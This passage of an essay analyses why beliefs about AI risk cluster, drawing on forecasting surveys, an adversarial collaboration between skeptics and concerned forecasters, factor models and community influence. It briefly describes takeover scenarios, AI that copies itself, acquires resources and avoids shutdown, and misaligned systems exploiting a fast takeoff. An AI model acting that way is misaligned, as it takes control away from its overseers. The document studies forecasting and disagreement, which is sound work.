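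McAleese calls these estimates very uncertain. Research could slow down once people have solved the easier problems, or speed up as more researchers join and learn which kind of AI they will have to align. His guess can still be compared with the answers of guests at the 2026 summit. Those who named earlier dates for AGI also gave somewhat higher risks, by very roughly one percentage point for each year earlier, so their answers show no sign of clustering more than this argument would justify.

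Putting a deadline on P(doom) can strengthen its link to timelines, even if safety work plays no part. If P(doom) covers only the years before 2100, someone who expects superintelligence in 2095 allows about five years for a catastrophe, so her P(doom) may be low even if she thinks superintelligence would be extremely dangerous.

The main counterargument is that waiting is dangerous too. McAleese distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come from a single event, such as the creation of a new technology. Aligned superintelligence might protect people from both, so delaying it could leave them exposed for longer. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, McAleese finds that state risks such as asteroids and nuclear war add only about 0.003% a year. The step risks from other new technologies, especially engineered pandemics,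 come to about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI.

These other dangers matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to delay AI, but they hardly affect the correlation between timelines and P(doom), because P(doom) is the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. The risk that a natural pandemic will destroy civilization in 2060 would, if anything, lower P(doom), since nobody would be left to build superintelligence.

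Delay could also make AI itself more dangerous. As computing gets cheaper, more groups can afford to build superintelligence, and McAleese worries that small ones would have no safety team. Early AI might also be safer because, as noted above, it would come from models trained on human text. Forethought weighs several such considerations and still thinks longer timelines quite likely mean less risk of an AI takeover. Soares also thinks more time would lower the risk. Most of his hope for survival comes from the chance that there is more time than he expects, and he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

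### How speed affects the risk

Takeoff speed probably has a larger effect on the risk. Planned Obsolescence proposes measuring it by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in one calendar year after AI has automated all of scientists' intellectual work. At 100 years of progress per year, a company with a six-month lead would be 50 years ahead of its rivals in weapons and manufacturing, compared with one year ahead at two years of progress per year. A misaligned system with a 50-year lead might not need anyone's cooperation to take over.

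Soares expects sharp jumps, arguing that someone who works out 90% of the design of a working nanomachine does not get 90% of its effect. Carlsmith responded in the same exchange with the example of airplanes. There is a clear difference between flying and not flying, but the first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic.

But a catastrophe does not require a fast takeoff. Carlsmith says others sometimes treat sudden takeoff as essential to the argument, but he does not. People could lose control gradually, as many companies deploy systems whose faults they have not noticed. Speed also matters less to someone who thinks alignment is easy, because a well-aligned system stays aligned even if it improves very quickly (although whoever controls it might not be well-meaning). The link between fast takeoff and P(doom) is positive and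 fairly strong, but it depends on what a person believes about alignment.

### How much disagreement about pace can explain

The ninth wave of LEAP, the expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides numbers for part of this link. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel forecast AI catastrophes under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. The slow and rapid scenarios resemble those in the economists' study, with AI as an assistant in one and as at least the equal of the best humans in the other. A disaster counts as a catastrophe if it kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

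| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel explained that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach this scale, since some expected earlier, smaller events to lead to protective laws.

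The figures for 2100 make it possible to calculate how far apart two people should be if they disagree only about pace. To keep the example simple, assume that progress will be either slow or rapid. Someone who gives rapid progress a probability p should arrive at an overall risk of

10% × p + 2% × (1 − p) = 2% + 8% × p.

If she gives rapid progress a 60% chance, her estimate of the risk is 6.8%. Someone who accepts the same two conditional forecasts but gives rapid progress only a 10% chance gets 2.8%. Their probabilities of rapid progress differ by a factor of six, but their risk estimates differ by a factor of only 2.4.

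Disagreement about pace alone can't push two people's answers more than a factor of five apart, because each answer is a weighted average of 2% and 10%. Adding the panel's moderate scenario wouldn't change this, provided its risk also lies between 2% and 10%. Realistic disagreements produce much smaller gaps. The middle half of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave the rapid scenario a probability between 7% and 20%, which would translate into risks between 2.6% and 3.6%.

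The limit applies only to pace up to 2030, because AI could still speed up after a slow start. Someone certain that AI won't reach human level this century might go far below 2%. A survey at the end of the 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of how much this wider disagreement about timelines matters. The organizers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

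That fourfold increase is smaller than the largest difference timelines could make, because the 0.225% already includes the superforecasters' 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Their figures imply a risk of about 0.11% if AGI does not arrive by then, so going from certainty that it will not to certainty that it will would raise the risk estimate about ninefold.

Agreement about AGI would have brought the two groups only a little closer. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards. When the organizers instead asked participants to assume transformative AI by 2070, the experts said 3% and the superforecasters 1%. On a log scale, a shared assumption about timelines removed between a fifth and a half of the disagreement.

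Some disagreements about AI risk are much larger than differences in timelines could explain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, a concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a skeptical group put it at 0.12%, a roughly 170-fold gap. Even if the first group were certain of rapid progress and the second certain of slow progress, a fivefold effect of timelines on risk would still leave more than a 30-fold gap, and a ninefold effect would leave about an 18-fold gap.

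These comparisons are rough. LEAP asked about the deaths of a tenth of humanity, the tournament asked about extinction, and an existential catastrophe can include futures in which most people survive. The forecasters were also different people, and the ratio between two medians may not match the ratio a typical person had in mind. The tournament's first question covered only extinction caused by AI and counted any fall below 5,000 people, while the later one was simply about human extinction.

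The estimates by Carlsmith and Soares avoid most of these problems because they concern the same outcome and come from two individuals. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85% for the first premise and kept his other answers, his P(doom) would rise from 5% to 7%, still far below Soares's 77%. The two men disagree mostly about what happens once powerful AI exists.

### Institutions

How competent institutions seem depends on what people expect them to deal with. Survey respondents asked "Will governments cope with advanced AI?" are likely to consider takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, so their answers will correlate with their beliefs about both. A better question would be how long a government would take to act after a clear warning. Beliefs about competence in this narrower sense are less strongly linked to the other two, but some links remain.

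Longer timelines give governments more time to act. The median LEAP expert put the chance of the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union restricting the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. By those forecasts, someone who expects superhuman AI in 2028 should think it will probably arrive before any such restriction, while someone who expects it in 2034 should think a restriction will probably come first. But the timing of restrictions also depends on AI progress. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models had already been released, but the suspension suggests that capable models can prompt governments to act.

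Forethought adds that governments will probably be better at using AI if they have longer to get used to it. It also sees drawbacks to a long wait. AI-generated misinformation could make agreement harder, and China is more likely to lead the field by 2045 than in 2027, which Forethought considers worse for the long-term future. The link between weak institutions and short timelines is positive but modest.

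A slow takeoff helps institutions more directly. It gives them more warning before they need a solution, and they can use AI systems that are still under control to help find one. Rapid progress could also damage the institutions. The median expert in LEAP sees a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. Without that assumption, the panel expected little change. Some experts pointed to better tools for surveillance and censorship. However, an authoritarian government is not necessarily bad at controlling AI, and might find a ban easier to enforce.

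Hard alignment and weak institutions both raise P(doom), but believing in one gives little reason to believe in the other. Alignment difficulty is mainly a matter of engineering, while institutional competence is mainly a matter of politics. If alignment is hard in a way that causes visible accidents, governments may respond better than they would to a problem nobody can see, which would make the link slightly negative. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith also raises the possibility that alignment is easy and people fail anyway.

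### From beliefs to policies

The case for a short delay in AI development depends on how much the delay would change the risk, so a high P(doom) is not enough to justify one. Suppose one person has a P(doom) of 90% and thinks an extra year of research would lower it by a tenth of a percentage point, while another has a P(doom) of 10% and thinks the year would lower it by a full point. The second person has the better reason to support a one-year pause, although the first may have a better reason to support a permanent ban.

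McAleese's rule is that delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than it raises the risk from everything else. If the 8% risk from other new technologies were spread evenly over a century, it would be about 0.08 percentage points a year, far less than the one point he credits to alignment research. He therefore thinks an extra year would probably help, but he opposes a delay of centuries because the yearly gains from research would eventually fall below the yearly risk from other technologies. Someone who accepts his estimate of AI risk but thinks engineered pandemics are much more dangerous could reasonably want AI sooner.

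Fear of a fast takeoff might be another reason to oppose a pause. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a moratorium on large training runs would increase the compute overhang, so progress might jump when the moratorium ended. It also argues that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month beforehand, because by then researchers could study the systems that matter.

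Even people who agree on every forecast can have good reasons for different priorities. Forethought advises experienced researchers who want to prevent an AI takeover to focus on the possibility that AI arrives very soon, when there would be little time to train anyone else. It advises funders to plan for dates closer to 2035, because useful projects take time to absorb large sums. Overall, it is reasonable that people who worry more about AI are more likely to support slower development, but beliefs about risk are only a weak guide to which policy to choose.

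### The links side by side

The strengths in this table are rough judgments of the arguments, not measured correlations.

| Pair | Main argument for a positive link | Main argument against | Sign | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early AI and fast takeoff | If progress is easy, AI comes early and improves fast | Useful AI speeds up research in a gradual takeoff | Disputed, probably positive | Weak |
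| Fast takeoff and hard alignment | Fewer chances to learn from weaker systems | Some faults stay hidden at any speed | Positive | Moderate |
| Early AI and hard alignment | Indirect, through takeoff | Early AI would probably come from models trained on human text | Unclear | Near zero |
| Early AI and weak institutions | Less time to prepare | Capable models prompt governments to act | Positive | Weak |
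| Fast takeoff and weak institutions | Less warning and less help from controlled AI | Obvious danger may speed up the response | Positive | Moderate |
| Hard alignment and weak institutions | Very little | Visible accidents lead to action | Unclear | Near zero |
| Early AI and high P(doom) | Less time for safety work | Delay may put AI in more hands | Positive | Moderate |
| Fast takeoff and high P(doom) | Harder to correct mistakes or resist a takeover | People could also lose control gradually | Positive | Fairly strong |
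| High P(doom) and support for slower AI | Delay may reduce the risk | Delay may not help and has its own dangers | Positive | Moderate |

Takeoff speed has the best-justified links to the other beliefs. Someone who changes her mind about it should reconsider her views on alignment, institutions and P(doom), whereas a new estimate of when AI will arrive gives her less reason to revise her other beliefs. The two near-zero rows are the best places to look for excess correlation. If people who agree about takeoff speed still tend to believe both that alignment is hard and that AI will arrive early, or both that alignment is hard and that institutions are weak, the arguments reviewed here would not explain why.

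## Habits of thought that may drive many answers at once

The arguments give people little reason to connect the belief that AI will arrive early with the belief that alignment will be hard, but an underlying habit of thought could still link the two. For example, people may accept or reject both beliefs depending on how easily theoretical arguments persuade them.

### The one-factor model

The simplest version of this idea is the one-factor model. It treats each answer as the sum of a part that depends on the disposition and a remainder that has nothing to do with the disposition or with the other answers. If we measure everything in standard deviations from the average, two answers might look like this:

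hard alignment = 0.7 × disposition + remainder

early AI = 0.5 × disposition + another remainder

The 0.7 and 0.5 are called loadings, and each is the correlation between one answer and the disposition. The correlation between the two answers is the product of their loadings, 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, even though the answers have no logical link. Among people with the same disposition, only the remainders differ, and since these are unrelated, the correlation disappears.

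Testing this requires a separate measure of the disposition, preferably from questions that have nothing to do with AI. If d is the disposition, the correlation between answers x and y with d held fixed is

(r_xy − r_xd × r_yd) / √[(1 − r_xd²)(1 − r_yd²)].

If two answers correlate at 0.35 with each other, and at 0.7 and 0.5 with a disposition, their partial correlation controlling for the disposition is zero. If the two answers correlated at 0.5 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.24, and something else would have to explain it. An imprecise measure of the disposition can also leave a correlation behind. If the questionnaire measured the disposition with a reliability of 0.6, the partial correlation in the first example would be 0.18, even if the disposition fully explained why the answers correlate.

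A survey of all four main cruxes would allow a second test that doesn't require measuring the disposition. If the loadings are 0.5 for early AI, 0.7 for hard alignment, 0.6 for fast takeoff and 0.4 for weak institutions, the four cruxes can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives the same product each time.

| First pair | Second pair | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
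| Early AI and hard alignment: 0.35 | Fast takeoff and weak institutions: 0.24 | 0.084 |
| Early AI and fast takeoff: 0.30 | Hard alignment and weak institutions: 0.28 | 0.084 |
| Early AI and weak institutions: 0.20 | Hard alignment and fast takeoff: 0.42 | 0.084 |

If believing in a fast takeoff also gave people a reason to expect alignment to be hard, the correlation between those two beliefs might rise from 0.42 to 0.60. The last product would then be 0.12 and no longer equal the other two, so a single disposition could not account for the pattern. Three equal products would not prove that a disposition is responsible, though, because the same pattern would appear if people based their views on timelines, alignment and institutions entirely on their view of takeoff speed.

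### Two months of organized disagreement

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters discussed existential threats for four months in the 2022 tournament without changing each other's views much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments about AI.

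The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration with 22 participants in April and May 2023. In this kind of project, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. A version of the paper later appeared in the journal Risk Analysis.

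In the tournament, all eleven skeptics had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted eleven people likely to say more than 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and ended up with AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI.

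The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The skeptics read about the case for AI risk, and most attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes.

At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The researchers counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

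Adversarial collaborations between scholars have also had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and about 41% said it was complicated. Scholars in such projects often run new studies together, whereas the institute's participants had little new evidence beyond each other's arguments.

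Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the groups had misunderstood each other. This seems unlikely to be the main problem, because each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group would have. But people can summarize an argument without fully understanding it, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

Another possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts for the most promising ones. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

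The researchers illustrate its effect with two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, would put the chance of catastrophe at about 0.2% whatever METR found. Yael would put it at 30.5% if METR found these abilities and 19.4% if it did not. She gave METR a 31.5% chance of finding them, and Blake gave it 15%. The researchers averaged over the possible results, using a probability between these two, and expected the answer to reduce the pair's disagreement by 5.35%, or about one percentage point.

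Yael would probably become less worried, and that would shrink the gap more than any increase in Blake's worry. A positive finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but she saw only a 1% chance of such a finding.

The 5% figure is for a single question, and several surprises together might have a larger effect, so it does not show that events before 2030 hardly matter. There is also a mathematical limit on how much a skeptic can expect to change her mind. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it above 1%, because those cases alone would bring her average future estimate above 0.1%.

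One question would probably have increased the disagreement. It asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their P(doom) by 2030. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not have changed their estimates either way, while concerned participants would have become much less worried if the researchers did so and somewhat more worried if they did not. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably have taken a change of mind by people whose reasoning they trusted as a sign of important new evidence, rather than simply deferring to them.

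### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' long-term forecasts were more alike in some ways. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

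The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes in which AI causes extinction, halves the human population, or lowers average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The medians show how each group spread the risk over the next thousand years.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
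| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of severe harm for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. But the two groups may have been worried about different events. For the period before 2100, the concerned group gave a 12% chance of AI intentionally causing extinction, and the skeptics gave 0.02%. The skeptics were more worried about people misusing AI in ways that greatly reduce well-being, giving it a 4% chance compared with the concerned group's 2%. Forecasts about the year 3023 are also mostly guesswork, as many participants emphasized.

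Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the two groups had "fundamental worldview disagreements" about matters beyond AI, such as what counts as good evidence. They inferred this from what 22 people wrote and said, without separately measuring their worldviews. Participants' conditional forecasts could also be unstable. The median concerned participant considered two escalating AI disasters by 2030 a very bad sign after about ten minutes' thought, but a good sign when asked to spend about an hour on it.

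The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data package contains each participant's conditional forecasts. These data can't test the one-factor model well, because the researchers chose people with opposite views, which makes beliefs look closely linked when the groups are combined. Within a group of eleven, a correlation must be about 0.6 to be statistically significant.

### The burden of proof

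Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. Many skeptics thought it extraordinary to claim that humans, who have existed for hundreds of thousands of years, will be wiped out within decades. Concerned participants thought it more extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely alongside something smarter than they are, and pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents.

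One concerned participant used "default-success" for the assumption that humanity survives unless several things go wrong, and "default-failure" for the assumption that it dies out unless several things go right. Suppose someone thinks five things must all go wrong for humanity to die out. If she gives each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, she gets an extinction risk of about 3%. If she instead thinks five things must all go right for humanity to survive, the same probabilities give her a risk of about 97%. Habitually starting from one default could therefore shift her answers about alignment and institutions as well as her P(doom).

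But the default may also be a conclusion people reach by studying AI. Someone who decides that its goals will probably be wrong has a reason to think survival needs a special explanation. To find out whether the default came first, researchers could ask the same people where the burden of proof lies for other dangers, such as engineered viruses. If people who assume failure for AI also assume it for those dangers, a general habit becomes more plausible.

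### Base rates and mechanisms

Many skeptics relied on base rates, meaning how often something has happened in comparable cases. They noted that technologies usually spread slowly and that detailed predictions of disaster usually fail. They distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behavior. Concerned participants were more willing to reason from a mechanism, such as the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They thought AI would change the world too much for past frequencies to be a good guide.

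Trust in base rates could produce several beliefs at once. People who have it tend to expect slow adoption, a gradual takeoff and institutions that eventually respond, and to think extinction is very unlikely. But the skeptics still expected very capable AI this century. If trust in base rates separates the groups, the question about when very capable AI will arrive would have a loading close to zero in the one-factor model. This trust may mostly affect what people expect to happen after AI becomes capable.

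The two groups' methods also overlapped. The comparison with extinct mammals uses a base rate, and one concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species have died out following human arrival. Choosing comparable cases requires a view of what AI is like, so some of the apparent disagreement about method may actually be about AI.

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has described a similar divide within AI safety. People who take an engineering approach start from problems in current systems and ask which ones will get worse. Those who take a philosophy approach imagine very advanced systems and use thought experiments to work out what could go wrong. Steinhardt started out mostly on the engineering side but came to think that engineers should take thought experiments more seriously, because AI systems have repeatedly gained abilities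 that people did not expect from experience with smaller ones. His change of mind suggests that a person's approach is not simply a fixed trait and can shift with evidence about AI.

Personality might play a part too. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered emails more readily, which suggests they may have been more conscientious. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. But nobody appears to have given the participants a personality test, and superforecasters may simply have had more practice at this kind of work. The institute also wants to know whether people who trust multi-step arguments about AI trust them in other debates, which would be a more direct test of whether habits of thought shape their answers.

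### Tools and agents

Field's survey found one cluster of statements describing AI as a controllable tool and another describing it as an uncontrollable agent. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration put more weight on AI remaining a tool, with effects similar to those of the internet. Someone who pictures a tool will find it natural to think that people can switch it off, that it won't want anything and that accidents will be limited, while someone who pictures an agent will more readily imagine it resisting.

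The picture of AI as having no goals of its own is less likely than trust in base rates to reflect a general habit of thought, because it is a claim about AI. If the claim is true, people should worry less about AI resisting control, so much of the correlation between these views may be warranted. The correlation would be stronger than warranted if the picture were just a first impression that people never checked against what AI systems do.

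People can also reach a low P(doom) without thinking of AI as a tool. Some skeptics expected AIs to be agents, but thought that other systems or human institutions would control them, or that they would learn human values from their training. Others thought an AI could have so many possible goals that few would involve killing everyone. One skeptic put the chance of an AI seeking human extinction at 15% and added that some other skeptics would consider this high.

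### Expecting things to go well

Some people who worry about AI suspect that many machine-learning researchers assume things will go well unless there is overwhelming evidence to the contrary. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad long-term effects, such as human extinction. These critics struggle to square that result with how little alarm they see in the field. In their view, researchers wait for an unmistakable warning and are reassured when their colleagues seem calm.

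The assumption could make people more optimistic about alignment and institutions, since it leads them to expect someone to solve any serious problem. It doesn't obviously affect timelines, and it may affect people's actions more than their forecasts. In 2001, Yudkowsky used a toll bridge to illustrate two kinds of caution. Someone estimating the bridge's revenue is cautious if they assume half the expected traffic, but its engineer is cautious if she designs it for ten times the expected traffic. A researcher who predicts modest effects from AI because this sounds cautious is using the first kind where the second may be more appropriate.

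Another possible explanation for the survey answers is that many researchers have no settled probability of catastrophe in mind and simply write down a number when asked. Their calm would then reflect distrust of abstract arguments, not an expectation that things will go well. To distinguish the two, a survey could include a question about an equally speculative benefit of AI, such as a cure for aging. Optimists should be more willing to believe in the benefit than in a catastrophe, while people who distrust abstract arguments should doubt both.

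### Feelings about AI and general pessimism

The affect heuristic is the habit of judging something by how one feels about it. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that people who like a technology tend to see its benefits as large and its risks as small, although technologies with large benefits are often dangerous. Telling people that nuclear power was highly beneficial made them rate its risks lower, even though they had learned nothing about the risks. If people judge AI this way, those who expect large benefits from it should tend to have a low P(doom).

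The most outspoken accelerationists fit this pattern, but so would someone with good reasons to think alignment is easy, because a system that does what its developers intend is both more useful and less dangerous.

The adversarial collaboration provides some evidence against the heuristic as a general explanation. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, while the median skeptic gave 2%. The highest forecast among the skeptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest among the concerned participants, 15%. The people who feared AI most therefore expected much more from it economically. But fast growth isn't necessarily a benefit, and these participants had thought about AI for many hours. The heuristic may influence people more when they answer quickly.

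General pessimism, a tendency to expect the worst from any danger, is one possible reason the Forecasting Research Institute found a high correlation between people's estimates for AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics in the 2022 tournament. As an invented example, if estimates for the three dangers all correlated at 0.5, the one-factor model would give each a loading of 0.71. Pessimism would then account for half of the variation in AI estimates (0.71²), and the other half would be specific to AI.

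Part of that correlation may be warranted. Someone who thinks governments are bad at handling emergencies has a reason to worry about all three dangers, and AI could help people make biological weapons. As noted earlier, people's habits with small numbers could also produce the correlation without any pessimism.

Pessimism does not fully explain the gap between the groups either. In percentage points, the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. Equally strong pessimism about every danger would not produce such different gaps, although it could affect AI forecasts more because less data constrains them. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration were also not especially optimistic, since they saw a 30% chance of severe harm from AI within a thousand years. Several of them considered even a 1% risk of catastrophe worryingly high.

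### When a disposition discredits a belief

A belief that comes from a habit of thought can still be true. How much weight it deserves depends on whether the habit responds to the facts. If a person would predict disaster from any new technology, her prediction of disaster from AI is little evidence about AI. But if she predicts disaster only when a technology has certain features, and such predictions have usually been right, her habit is a reason to take her seriously. Even then, when the habit fails, the answers it produces will tend to be wrong together.

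Superforecasters' strong record comes mostly from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, so it may not justify their trust in base rates over longer periods. In one large forecasting project, the average question was open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts forecasting 25 years ahead have beaten simple extrapolation from base rates on at least some kinds of questions, though they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead or less.

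In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters more so, which is some evidence that trusting base rates leads people to underestimate technical progress. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because someone who underestimates how quickly AI learns mathematics can still be right that it will remain under control.

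Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration resolve by 2030, so the researchers will then be able to compare how accurately the two groups predicted the same events. They leave open how much a good record by 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100. No forecaster can build a record on human extinction, so trusting either habit will still require judging how closely AI resembles the cases where that habit has worked.

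## How communities sort and reinforce beliefs

People in a community can come to hold the same set of beliefs even if they think in different ways, because they learn from each other which opinions go together. People join because of one belief and then encounter the community's other beliefs and its vocabulary. They start to defer to respected members, and those who still disagree leave or keep quiet.

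A hypothetical population of 400 people illustrates how each step affects correlations. At the start, 100 people hold each combination of views on whether AI will arrive early or late and whether alignment is hard or easy. Then 100 of the people who expect AI early join a community whose leading members think alignment is hard. Half of the newcomers already agree with them.

| Stage | Early, hard | Early, easy | Late, hard | Late, easy | Correlation |
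| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before anyone joins | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 people join | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 25 members adopt the usual view of alignment | 125 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 15 more defer to a leader | 140 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 0.20 |
| The last 10 dissenters stop answering surveys | 140 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0.24 |

Joining a community doesn't change anyone's beliefs, so the correlation stays at zero. When dissenters go quiet, the measured correlation rises even though nobody has changed their mind. A second community can double the correlation that persuasion produces. If 100 people who expect AI to arrive late join a group that thinks alignment is easy, and 40 of them adopt that view, the correlation before anyone goes quiet is 0.40 instead of 0.20.

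### Learning what goes with what

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a typical way into the AI safety community. A computer science student worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads books like *Superintelligence*, follows online forums and decides to work on reducing risks from AI. She then takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety research from the forums in her spare time. She may learn what the people around her think about takeoff speed before she has thought about it herself. The example is hypothetical. Ahmed and colleagues say it approximates a real path, but it doesn't show how many people follow that path.

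People often learn which opinions go together without learning why, as Converse argued. He expected most Americans of his time to know that communists were supposed to be atheists, but doubted that more than a quarter would try to explain the connection. A newcomer to an AI safety forum can likewise learn within a week that people there expect takeoff to be fast and alignment to be hard, but take much longer to learn the argument that connects the two beliefs.

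People can also find good arguments for a combination of beliefs that arose by accident. In Converse's day, the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of small-town Republicans. About eighty years earlier, it had important alliances with the urban left, and people had used temperance doctrines to justify those alliances equally well.

If communities teach beliefs in packages, their most involved members should have the most tightly linked beliefs. Converse found this pattern when he compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of the public. The table gives the average strength of association between opinions, where 0 means none and 1 means a perfect match.

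| Opinions compared | Candidates | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

On average, the candidates' opinions on a domestic issue and a foreign issue were slightly more closely linked than the public's opinions on two domestic issues. By analogy, the beliefs of leading figures in the AI debate are probably more closely linked than those of most researchers.

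But involved people have also thought more about the subject, and thinking can make beliefs more consistent. Converse describes an experiment in which the psychologist McGuire scattered the parts of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students. Nobody told the students the statements were connected, but their answers were less contradictory when they took the questionnaire again a week later.

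Comparing several pairs of beliefs would help separate the effects of careful thought from those of social learning. Careful thought should mainly strengthen links that good arguments support, such as the link between expecting a fast takeoff and expecting alignment to be hard. Social learning could strengthen any link, even one that arguments hardly support, such as the link between expecting AI to arrive early and expecting alignment to be hard. If this second link is much stronger among longtime community members than among newcomers, social learning is a more likely explanation than careful thought.

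### Borrowed opinions

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspects that few of the people who state a timeline have worked it out for themselves. He worries that people all treat each other's views as independent, when those views may all come from the same ten or so people.

A small survey in October 2022 gives some support to this. It asked users of two forums where people discuss AI risk whose views on timelines they relied on most, and 91 people answered. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of transformative AI. But people who said they relied on themselves may not have been very independent. One commenter on the results admitted that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had largely shaped even the views they thought were their own. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* tried to avoid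 this problem by asking experts to answer from their own model of the world and not defer to others.

Deference links two beliefs only if people defer to the same person about both. Suppose one leader expects AI to arrive early and alignment to be hard, while another expects AI to arrive late and alignment to be easy. If everyone picks one leader and copies both answers, the correlation between the two beliefs among followers is 1. If they instead pick a leader at random for each question, the correlation is about zero. An expert on chip production may be worth following on timelines, but that is a poor reason to copy her views on whether governments will cope with AI.

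There is much less evidence about dissenters. Surveys of a community's current members miss the people who have left, and nobody appears to have found them and asked why they left.

### A model of trust

Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, use a computer model to show that people who only want the truth can end up with linked beliefs about unrelated questions. Simulated people repeatedly choose between two options, as doctors might choose between two pills. They know how well one option works but not whether the other is better. Each person tests whichever option they currently favor and shares the results honestly. If everyone fully trusts everyone else's results, the group always ends up in agreement.

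Weatherall and O'Connor gave each simulated person two unrelated questions of this kind and made trust depend on how similar people's beliefs were. If two people's probabilities differ by a on one question and by b on the other, the distance between them is

d = √(a² + b²).

When one of them reports a result, the other's confidence that it really occurred is

1 − d × m × (1 − p), or zero if this is negative.

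Here m is the strength of mistrust and p is the probability the listener gave the result before hearing about it. The listener fully trusts someone with identical beliefs, and trust falls as the distance between their beliefs grows.

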